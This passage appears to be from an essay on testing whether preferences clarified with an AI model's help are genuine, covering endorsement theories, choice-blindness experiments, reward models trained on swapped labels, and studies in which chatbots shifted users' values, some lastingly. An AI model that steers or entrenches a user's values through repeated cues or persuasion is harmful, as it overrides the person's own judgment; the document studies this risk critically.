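Mega and Volz (2014), in *Thinking about thinking*, come fairly close to the view that when an experience resists words, people should trust their first reaction and a helper should record it without asking further questions. They distinguish having an experience from having a belief about it, and argue that someone who puts an experience into words may form a false belief about it and then act on that belief. They suggest that in such cases reflection disrupts intuitions that were working well, contrary to the common view that it corrects hasty ones.

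For faces, the evidence supports them, because the robber's actual appearance shows who was right. The jam and course studies rely instead on expert ratings, which are a much poorer standard. Wilson and colleagues concede this when they ask what harm there is in preferring a different brand from the experts. A student who moves away from the experts' ranking may have moved away from her own taste, or she may have discovered that she cares about something the experts ignore. Even if the experts are right about jam, the students who agreed with them may still have thought about their choices. As *The MIT Press Reader* says, the study does not show how they reached their ratings.

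The jam study also had a procedural problem. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they had to remember how each one tasted after trying the others. Five participants in an early version gave their reasons right after each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. That sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that the delay caused some of the other students' lower agreement with the experts.

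A bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking about them, has held up poorly. In an early experiment, 60% of participants chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25%, the rate expected from guessing, after deliberating. But the deliberators had to work from memory after seeing about 40 facts in random order, and the experimenters had decided which car was best. When other researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them, most chose the car that suited their own priorities, however they had decided. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. These results count against a general rule that people choose better when they think less. They don't refute the poster study, which was about explaining a taste, not distraction.

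The poster study is the best evidence that giving reasons can lead someone away from what she wants, because it measures each student's choice by her own later satisfaction. But the study was small, the students were choosing among free posters, and the follow-up came only a few weeks later. Someone can also be satisfied with a preference she ought to give up. Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice as a reaction people would do well to change by examining their reasons. Someone who distrusts a new colleague may be picking up real signs of dishonesty that she can't name, or she may be reacting to an accent. Both feel like a hunch, and asking "What exactly did he do?" is one of the few ways to tell them apart. If her distrust then fades because she can't find grounds for it, we can't tell from that alone whether the change is overshadowing or an improvement.

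Carmita Wood's unease was well founded even though it was hard to put into words, and finding a better word for it helped her more than leaving it unspoken would have. So difficulty in stating a preference is weak evidence about whether the preference is a good one. It is better evidence that the statement is incomplete, which is likely when the person has long experience but has had few occasions to talk about it.

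### Learning a preference from reactions

Polanyi's witness could recognize a nose but not describe one, which suggests that a helper can offer examples and ask for a reaction instead of asking for a description. An assistant could describe two realistic weeks, one on the ward and one in the management post, and ask the nurse which she would rather have. She could then respond to a whole week, including things she would never list. Asking how each week makes her feel, without asking why, is probably safe too, since Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which attending to a feeling did not disrupt attitudes the way explaining it did.

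Comparisons have their own biases, as the experiments on bets and road safety showed, and whoever describes the two weeks chooses what to include. Comparisons also don't show why someone prefers an option. If the nurse picks the ward every time, it could be for the patients, for the company of the other nurses, or because nobody emails her at home. The assistant can test these reasons by changing one detail at a time. If she still turns down a management week with two days at the bedside, but accepts one in which work ends at five o'clock, then "I want to stay close to patients" probably isn't the main reason.

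She will still need a sentence eventually, because she has to tell the hospital something and because her reactions to imaginary weeks give an assistant little guidance about a job that resembles none of them. It seems best to collect her reactions before anyone proposes a wording, and to leave a few out of the drafting so that the sentence can be checked against them. If the sentence implies that she would prefer a week she had already rejected, it has left something out. Asking for new reactions after she has heard the sentence would be a weaker check, because she may choose the week that fits it.

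## Endorsement on reflection

Comparing a sentence with the nurse's earlier reactions shows whether it fits them, but she may have good reasons to depart from those reactions. Under a different test, a change of preference is legitimate if she approves of it on reflection.

The argument for this test starts with the fact that people do not endorse everything they want. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette and also wishes she didn't. The next premise is that nobody can judge better than the person herself which of her desires she endorses, because that depends on what she concludes when she thinks about them. So if she thinks about a new preference and approves of it, other people have no grounds for saying it isn't really hers. An assistant could apply the test by asking the nurse, after a pause, whether she is content to want what she now says she wants.

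### Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its modern form in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. She has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but she doesn't want it to make her take the drug. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" only for wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. An unwilling addict has such a volition because he both craves the drug and wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on.

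A person can take sides among her own desires by wanting one of them to determine what she does. If the nurse is drawn to both the salary and the ward, but wants her choice to rest on her attachment to the ward, she has sided with that attachment.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, or self-government. A common complaint is that it leaves unclear what "identifying" with a desire means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two readings. On the first, identifying with a desire means admitting that it is part of you, so even the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. On the second, it means approving of the desire, so people fail to identify with many desires that are plainly theirs. Approval may be enough to make a preference someone's own, but it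 can hardly be necessary. Suppose the nurse is drawn to the ward partly by its regular hours, and thinks less of herself for it. An assistant that kept only the preferences she approved of would leave out one of her actual reasons.

Gerald Dworkin added a condition on the reflection itself. In his early account, a person had to identify with her desires with "procedural independence," which hypnosis, manipulation or coercive persuasion would destroy. He later dropped the requirement that she identify with them, partly in response to the complaint about approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he instead required that she be able to ask whether she does. The nurse could meet this condition without ever having examined her wish for regular hours, as long as she was able to.

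In 1991 John Christman shifted attention to how the desire developed. His central condition, quoted by Mele (2020) in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing had inhibited her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. This account can distinguish approving of a preference from approving of how it was acquired. The nurse might like her new sentence and still object to having acquired it through flattery.

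Christman later replaced identification with a weaker requirement, that the person not feel alienated from the preference when she reflects on it in light of its history. Quante criticizes this change in *Autonomous by Default* (2013). The weaker requirement is easier to meet, since a preference now counts as the person's own unless she would disown it. But it also handles the nurse's wish for regular hours better than Frankfurt's account does, because she can be a little ashamed of the wish without disowning it.

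### The regress of approvals

If a desire becomes a person's own only when a higher-order desire approves of it, the higher-order desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. If the chain stops at the second level, a critic will ask why a second-order desire counts without approval when a first-order desire does not. People's judgments about their own desires can be rationalizations, and they are not obviously more authentic than the desires themselves.

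Frankfurt replied with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures may check the result more than once, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person who endorses a desire wholeheartedly has no remaining conflict to give her a reason to evaluate it again at a higher level.

This explains why people can stop reflecting without being arbitrary. It doesn't show that their answer is right, since someone who makes the same mistake every time she checks a sum will also get matching answers. Christman and others therefore tried to end the regress by placing conditions on how people reflect. That reply seems more useful for an assistant, which needs to know whether anything, above all its own influence, has distorted the nurse's reflection, and doesn't need her to approve of her own approval.

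### When the helper has changed the judge

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come, by her own reflection, to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as gifted but has many other interests, and their dean wishes she would produce more. Without telling Beth, the dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and weaken any that compete. Beth then examines her new priorities and is content with them. She meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Ann does, but Mele concludes that only Ann is autonomous in holding these values.

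Beth's approval carries little weight because it comes from values the brainwashers installed. Christman's 1991 condition appears to give the right result, since the old Beth would surely have resisted if she had seen what was happening. His later version may not, because if the new Beth learns what the dean did, she may be grateful for the life she now thinks best. Telling someone the history of a preference helps only if she still has other values by which to judge it.

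One might reply that nursing school also changes people's values, and that nobody dismisses graduates' approval of their training as worthless, even though they judge it partly by standards it taught them. But nursing students differ from Beth in two ways. They could question what their teachers told them along the way, and they kept most of their earlier values, including some that could have turned them against the profession. Both differences are matters of degree, so it seems best to give a person's endorsement more weight when the helper has left more of her outlook unchanged.

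By that standard, the nurse is in a good position to judge her new ranking after a single twenty-minute conversation. The conversation may change how she ranks pay against bedside work, but it probably won't change her honesty, her dislike of flattery or her memory of the desk job she turned down, and any of these might lead her to reject the new ranking. She would be in a worse position after a year of daily conversations in which an assistant had helped her reinterpret her career, her friendships and her idea of a good life.

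### Approving an answer one never gave

By then, Beth really has the values she approves of. Psychologists have found that people will also approve of answers they never gave, even without brainwashing. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, an effect known as choice blindness.

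Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and gave each of them a two-page survey on a clipboard. The procedure went as follows:

1. The participant rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper.
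2. When she folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and stayed there.
3. When she returned to the first page, her ratings were unchanged, but the statements that the slip had covered now had the opposite meaning. One had said that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism, and now said that they ought to be permitted to.
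4. The experimenter asked her to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were reversed.

Participants caught 47% of the reversals, including those where they only said afterward that something had seemed wrong. When they noticed a reversal, they usually assumed they had misread the question. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People were more likely to catch a reversal if they had felt strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

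Some of these people might merely have trusted the form. To check whether they also argued for the views on it, Hall and colleagues gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. These participants had an opinion on paper, believed it was theirs, and gave reasons for it, so an assistant that asked only "Is this your view, and why?" would have concluded that they endorsed it.

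Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the procedure near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. People stated how they planned to vote and then rated 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. As they did so, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favored the other side, then stuck it over the original. The 113 people in this group explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing coalition.

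When asked again how they would vote, the participants moved an average of 16 points toward the false total on a 100-point scale, while a control group moved 2 points toward the true total. The study's headline figure of 48% open to changing coalition includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched sides, 19% went from a definite choice to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to a definite choice.

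### How far the approval goes

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the voting study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. The 56 people whom magicians approached on the streets of Buenos Aires did not notice 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate switched. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants did not notice 55% of the altered answers. The website then told everyone that a complex algorithm had matched them with the candidate they opposed. Of those with altered answers, 5% changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in the control group.

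The people in Buenos Aires explained that they had strong feelings against the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. In Sweden, about half of those who were not swayed by the false total mentioned their ideology or past votes. In both countries, people could accept a false record of particular opinions and still keep a choice they had other reasons for. The nurse's ten years of swapped shifts may protect her in a similar way, if she remembers them when the assistant shows her its sentence.

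Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, found a similar gap between explaining a view and holding it. They asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits such as trustworthiness, and secretly moved many of the answers toward the middle. When the experimenter told participants that most of their answers were "open-minded," 94% gave reasons why. But they then rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the control group did.

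Rieznik and colleagues also found weak evidence that people sense something is wrong with an altered answer. The online participants rated their confidence in each answer before hearing that they could change it. Their confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers they left in place, and 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. The six-point gap is far too small for an assistant to tell which of a user's answers are wrong, but an unexpected drop in confidence could be a reason to ask again.

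### How long the changed attitudes last

In these experiments people learned about the trick within minutes, so the changes had no chance to last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that kept the trick secret for a week. Participants rated political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. They accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week, and the experimenters explained the trick only after that last rating. The table shows the share of answers on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer, in a first experiment with 140 people and a second with 232.

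| Type of answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered and corrected | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Never altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

Strandberg and colleagues had asked half of the participants only to confirm each answer, and the other half to explain it as well. With both experiments combined, people who confirmed an altered answer moved about 20 points toward it on a 100-point scale, while people who also explained it moved about 30. Explainers caught slightly more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the result suggests a risk in checking for endorsement by asking people for their reasons. If an assistant writes a sentence and asks the nurse why she agrees with it, her explanation may strengthen a view she got from the assistant.

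People can also lose the memory they would need to notice a change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had missed an alteration later tried to recall their original answers. In 68% of cases, they remembered answering in the direction of the alteration.

### People who rate AI answers

The same weakness could affect the people whose judgments train AI systems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 annotators online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers. They chose the better answer in each pair and sometimes explained why on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as their choice. The annotators didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

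Fewer annotators adopted the swapped text than this suggests. Only 21% of the explanations clearly described the answer on the screen, while 34.5% described the answer the annotator had actually chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking. Many of these people had apparently approved a record of their choice without really reading it, which is different from being talked into a new view. Writers who accept an AI's draft may also be approving text they haven't really read.

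In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately swapped labels in a public collection of human judgments and trained reward models on the result. If $r$ is the score that a reward model gives an answer, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. A swapped label pushes the wrong way. In the simplest case, where everyone prefers answer A to answer B and a fraction $s$ of the labels is wrong, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$. That is about 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.85 at 30%, and zero at 50%. The better answer stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, but its lead keeps shrinking.

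Wu's results follow this pattern. The average gap fell by half with about 16% of the labels wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. The usual measure of accuracy counts only how often the better answer scores higher. In the small model, it dropped by just 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels wrong and 4.5 points with 30% wrong, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the damage. Errors did much more harm when Wu concentrated them on the closest pairs, where people presumably have the weakest preferences. With half the labels wrong, and so carrying no information, using the model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, as expected.

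The human study suggests that annotators would catch few errors if a developer asked them to confirm their recorded choices. The same probably applies to a user who glances through an assistant's profile of her values and clicks "looks right." These experiments do not show that 91% of human labels are wrong, or even that choice blindness corrupts them, because the swap took place after Wu's annotators had chosen, and an ordinary system would have recorded their choices correctly.

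The assistant also can't rely on its own sense of what was said. When Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost always objected, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that stores "wants to stay close to patients" and deletes what the nurse said first loses the evidence it would need to check what was said.

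### An endorsement worth relying on

The participants in the choice-blindness studies approved of their altered answers because they falsely believed they had given those answers themselves. Christman's requirement that people take the history into account therefore works better here than in Beth's case. Someone who learns that an experimenter moved her mark no longer has to defend the new answer to be consistent. If she keeps it because she finds her own arguments for it convincing, she has settled the question by her own judgment, and the change counts as a clarification despite its odd cause.

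Comparing two of the studies suggests that knowing how a preference arose may matter more than the passage of time. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) swapped photographs of faces and found that people's ratings shifted toward the faces they had supposedly chosen. They explained the trick that same day, and when 25 of the participants rated the faces again about 16 days later, the shift was gone. In Strandberg and colleagues' study, nobody explained the manipulation during the following week, and the shift in political attitudes partly lasted. The studies also differed in subject and length of delay, so this is only suggestive, and no one seems to have tested the two conditions in the same study.

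Delay still helps, since much of the political shift wore off within the week. It also means the person isn't asked for her approval just after hearing herself give reasons.

A person must also be able to say no, and permission alone doesn't ensure that. Strandberg and colleagues' participants had a "change" button but still accepted half of the altered answers. Wu's annotators could see only one answer, so they had nothing to compare it with. A person is much better able to refuse a sentence if she can see what she said earlier.

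For the nurse, this would mean looking at the question again a few days later. She would see her first statement, that pay mattered most, next to the later one about patients, and she would know which one the assistant had drafted and what it had asked her in between. If she then says she agreed to the later statement only because it sounded good, the assistant should stop acting on it. If she keeps the statement, the assistant has good reason to rely on it, though less if the assistant has spent the past year reshaping the values she is judging by.

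## Stability over time

Returning to the nurse's statement after a few days shows whether she still approves of it. A simpler test is to ask her a new question, without the assistant, and see whether she still has the preference. If she says on Monday that she wants to stay close to patients, but says on Friday that pay matters most, Monday's statement probably came from the conversation with the assistant.

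A conversation makes some considerations more prominent than others, but only temporarily. A preference that existed only because the assistant kept mentioning patients should fade once the nurse is thinking about something else. A discovery should last, because it describes something that has been true of her for years. So should a decision, if she remembers her reasons. Researchers have the same worry about their results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. But they chose right after the conversation, so the shift may have been a recency effect.

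*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency over time among the marks of a genuine preference. It cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. Many of them apparently answered without having an opinion.

### A shift that was gone by the next task

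Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values when its instructions forbid it to take sides. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. All the dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to other people. One was about a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked their current city.

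Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Each model had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The third round had a new dilemma.

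The questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, which participants rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The answers give averages for four groups of values:

- openness to change (OC), such as independence and novelty
- self-enhancement (SE), such as success and power
- conservation (CO), such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for other people's welfare

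The first two make up a personal side and the last two a social side. The main score is the difference between the sides, with each group weighted by its number of items:

$$\text{score} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

Suppose a participant averages 4.5 for openness to change, 3.1 for self-enhancement, 4.0 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence. Her personal side comes to 3.9 and her social side to 4.3, so her score is −0.4. If self-enhancement alone then rises to 3.8, her score becomes −0.1. If she had instead raised every rating by the same amount, her score would not have changed, because the increases would cancel out.

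People's scores may also move because they have read another dilemma or answered more questions about values. Rahman and colleagues therefore subtracted the control group's change from the change in each chatbot group. If $\mu$ is a group's average score,

$$\text{effect} = (\mu_{\text{chat, later}} - \mu_{\text{chat, start}}) - (\mu_{\text{control, later}} - \mu_{\text{control, start}})$$

If the chatbot group's mean score rises from −0.4 to +0.1 while the control group's rises from −0.4 to −0.3, the effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.84, the standard deviation of scores in the first round, gives an effect size (d) of about 0.48, which is roughly medium by the usual conventions.

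The real effects were close to this. Just after the conversation, scores had moved toward the personal side by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37), relative to the control group. The shift came mainly from self-enhancement. Participants rated success and power more highly than before, while they rated concern for others about the same. After the next task, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

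The stability test predicts this return for an artifact, but the return was less complete than those figures suggest. Between the second and third rounds, the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group. The last questionnaire also came only minutes later and followed a new dilemma. The shift may have worn off by itself, or the new dilemma may have displaced it. If the new dilemma displaced it, the nurse might keep a shift like this for as long as she keeps thinking about the two jobs.

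Rahman and colleagues collected seven ratings of the chatbots from participants, including response quality, likability and trust. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values moved. This was not statistically significant, although a study this size could have missed a modest link. Asking the nurse whether the conversation was helpful and fair would probably reveal little about whether it had changed her priorities.

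The study cannot show why the conversations changed people's minds. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the shift may have come from extra thinking rather than from anything the chatbot wrote. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and people may be harder or easier to sway when the job offer is their own.

### How much answers vary without a helper

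If the nurse gives a different answer on Friday, that is evidence against Monday's answer only if the nurse would otherwise have been consistent. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistent people are when nobody is influencing them. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs recurred, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

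Three of the pairs were easy, and the 52 participants in the larger study gave their own usual answer to these about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. In one hard pair, the first patient stood to gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time, since either could be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

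Haste doesn't seem to explain why people's answers changed. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, and they were least consistent when their other choices suggested they had almost no preference between the two patients. In a similar study of 404 people, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

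Judgments of AI answers are at least as unsteady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. With so few people these figures are rough, but the second is not much better than chance.

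The nurse's choice is like the hard pairs, since each job is better in some ways, so she might well waver even if she had never spoken to an assistant. This limits what one follow-up question can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse with a settled preference would repeat her answer 95% of the time and a nurse with no preference half the time. One matching answer then favors a settled preference by less than two to one, while three in a row favor it by about seven to one. Those odds assume the answers are independent, but the nurse will remember what she said on Monday and may repeat it only to be consistent.

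Someone who wavers may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which developers can reasonably use. They also found that, in two collections of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters were no doubt careless, but Keswani and colleagues found that people who weighed more of the patients' characteristics were less consistent. A rule that keeps only stable answers may therefore also exclude people because they considered more.

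### Influence that lasts

The larger problem for the test is that some influence doesn't fade, or fades too slowly to notice. For instance, people who had accepted swapped answers still partly held the altered views a week later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, a chatbot spent five minutes arguing for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, or a stricter one if it was below. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When participants instead chatted about neutral topics, such as whether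 they preferred cats or dogs, their average rating didn't change. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing.

Teng and colleagues' chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again, so drift might explain the shift. The steady average after the neutral chats doesn't rule this out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses did rule it out. Their participants also rated the same acts every time and may have tried to match their last answer, whereas Rahman and colleagues used different questionnaire items in each round. That could partly explain why the shift Teng and colleagues found lasted two weeks and the one Rahman and colleagues found was gone within minutes. Another likely reason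 is that Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a view of a particular act, which is easier to remember than a slight change in the weight given to success.

Studies of political persuasion have followed people for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with a persuasive AI remained after a month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation about a policy. The AI had originally moved people 12.9 points toward its position on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points of that remained. Human persuaders, including champion debaters, had moved people 7.3 points, and their effect was no longer detectable. Most of the influence faded, as the stability test assumes, but slowly enough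 that many people would have passed a check a week later with a view that an AI had been instructed to promote.

Changes that people might welcome can last just as well. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), students did a 30-minute set of exercises designed to make them value helping others more. They read evidence that people are kinder than most of us assume, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. The effect was still there four weeks later (d = 0.43). *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with an AI increased people's intellectual humility (their readiness to admit they might be wrong), and that the effect was just as large two weeks later.

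*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory of value change that may explain why some of these effects last. A cue, such as a song, can make a value more prominent without the person noticing, but this usually wears off unless the cue is repeated. A change lasts longer if the person thinks it through and connects it with her other beliefs, as Arieli and colleagues' students did when they wrote their essays. But people can also do this with an idea that someone else has planted. So if the theory is right, the persistence of a preference is mainly evidence that the person has thought it through or been exposed to it often.

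Repetition is a particular problem with an assistant that keeps a profile. If the assistant brings up the nurse's stored sentence about patients whenever she asks about work, it is repeating the cue itself. After six months her preference may look very stable, but she has never been without the assistant long enough to test whether it is.

An answer can also stay the same because a misunderstanding persists. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so gives consistent answers to the wrong question. The nurse might likewise tell the assistant every month that she wants to stay close to patients, when she means that she wants to work on the same ward as her friends.

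### Preferences that rightly pass

A preference can also fail the test without having been a distortion. Suppose the nurse settles on the ward job on Monday after careful thought, then learns on Thursday that the ward will close next year. By Friday she wants the management post. Her decision on Monday was still a clarification, but the AI should not hold her to it.

Grief and moods are harder cases, because the facts about the jobs stay the same. If the nurse's father dies in the hospital in spring, she may be unable to face bedside work for months and then want it back by autumn. Her wish to leave would be a response to something that mattered a great deal to her, and no question or helper would have caused it. A bad night's sleep could also make her want to leave, but most people would give that wish less weight, and so, probably, would she once she had rested. How long a wish lasts doesn't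 explain the difference. The smoker who is trying to quit may lose her determination by evening while her craving keeps coming back, but few people would take the craving for what she really wants.

Keswani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their kidney data. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI that learns from them should give more weight to their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from people's choices alone and also need to know their reasons.

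Even when a shift in preference is an artifact and fades, people can act on it first. Hackenburg and colleagues also had an AI ask people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, these people gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity had already received the money.

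According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, the values active while someone is deciding predict the choice especially well, and people consult chatbots at that point. In their own study, participants wrote advice after the conversation but before the questionnaire that recorded the shift. Nobody scored which way the advice leaned, so the study doesn't show that the shift affected it. It does show that a temporary change can occur just when it could affect a decision.

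Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or again after a delay. The nurse can wait if the hospital gives her a week to reply. If it wants an answer tonight, the only check is to compare her final statement with what she said before the assistant influenced her.

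## Agreement with behavior

Under this test, a clarified preference should fit the person's behavior. If the hospital wants an answer tonight, the assistant can also compare the nurse's statement, "I want to stay close to patients," with what she has done. The statement fits, because before any assistant was involved, she had swapped out of administrative shifts for ten years and had once turned down a desk job.

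The test has three versions, and they can disagree:

- **Fit with past choices.** The assistant can check this at once, and its own influence can't have affected the record. But the record is a better check on a discovery than on a decision, because someone who has just settled a new question may have no relevant past, and someone who has changed her mind will contradict it.
- **Fit with later choices.** This can support a decision, but only after the nurse has replied to the hospital. By then the assistant may have influenced her actions as well as her words.
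- **Fit with choices made when nobody is asking.** This looks at what she does without anyone to impress, such as which job advertisements she reads at home.

### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from actual choices. As Hall and colleagues note, economists have often dismissed stated preferences altogether in favor of market decisions. The nurse loses nothing by saying that patients matter more than pay, but if she turns down the management post, she gives up its salary. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of people who report that relationships matter more than income and then choose better-paid jobs over more fulfilling ones.

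The size of the gap between attitudes and behavior varies widely. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) cites studies in which the average correlation between the two ranged from −0.20 to 0.73. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that is associated with the attitude. That share is about 53% for the highest correlation and 4% for the lowest, where people's behavior tended to go against their attitudes.

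Part of the gap comes from the audience, since people often state an attitude to others and then act in private. They also report their own behavior to others, so those reports have the same weakness. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* describes a Canadian survey that tried face-saving wording, meant to make it easier to admit breaking the rules. The wording changed answers by about 10 percentage points for behavior that the government had prescribed, such as wearing a mask in public, but by only about 3 points for risky behavior that it had not banned. So if the nurse tells the assistant that she always volunteers for ward shifts, that is still only a statement, and the rota would be better evidence.

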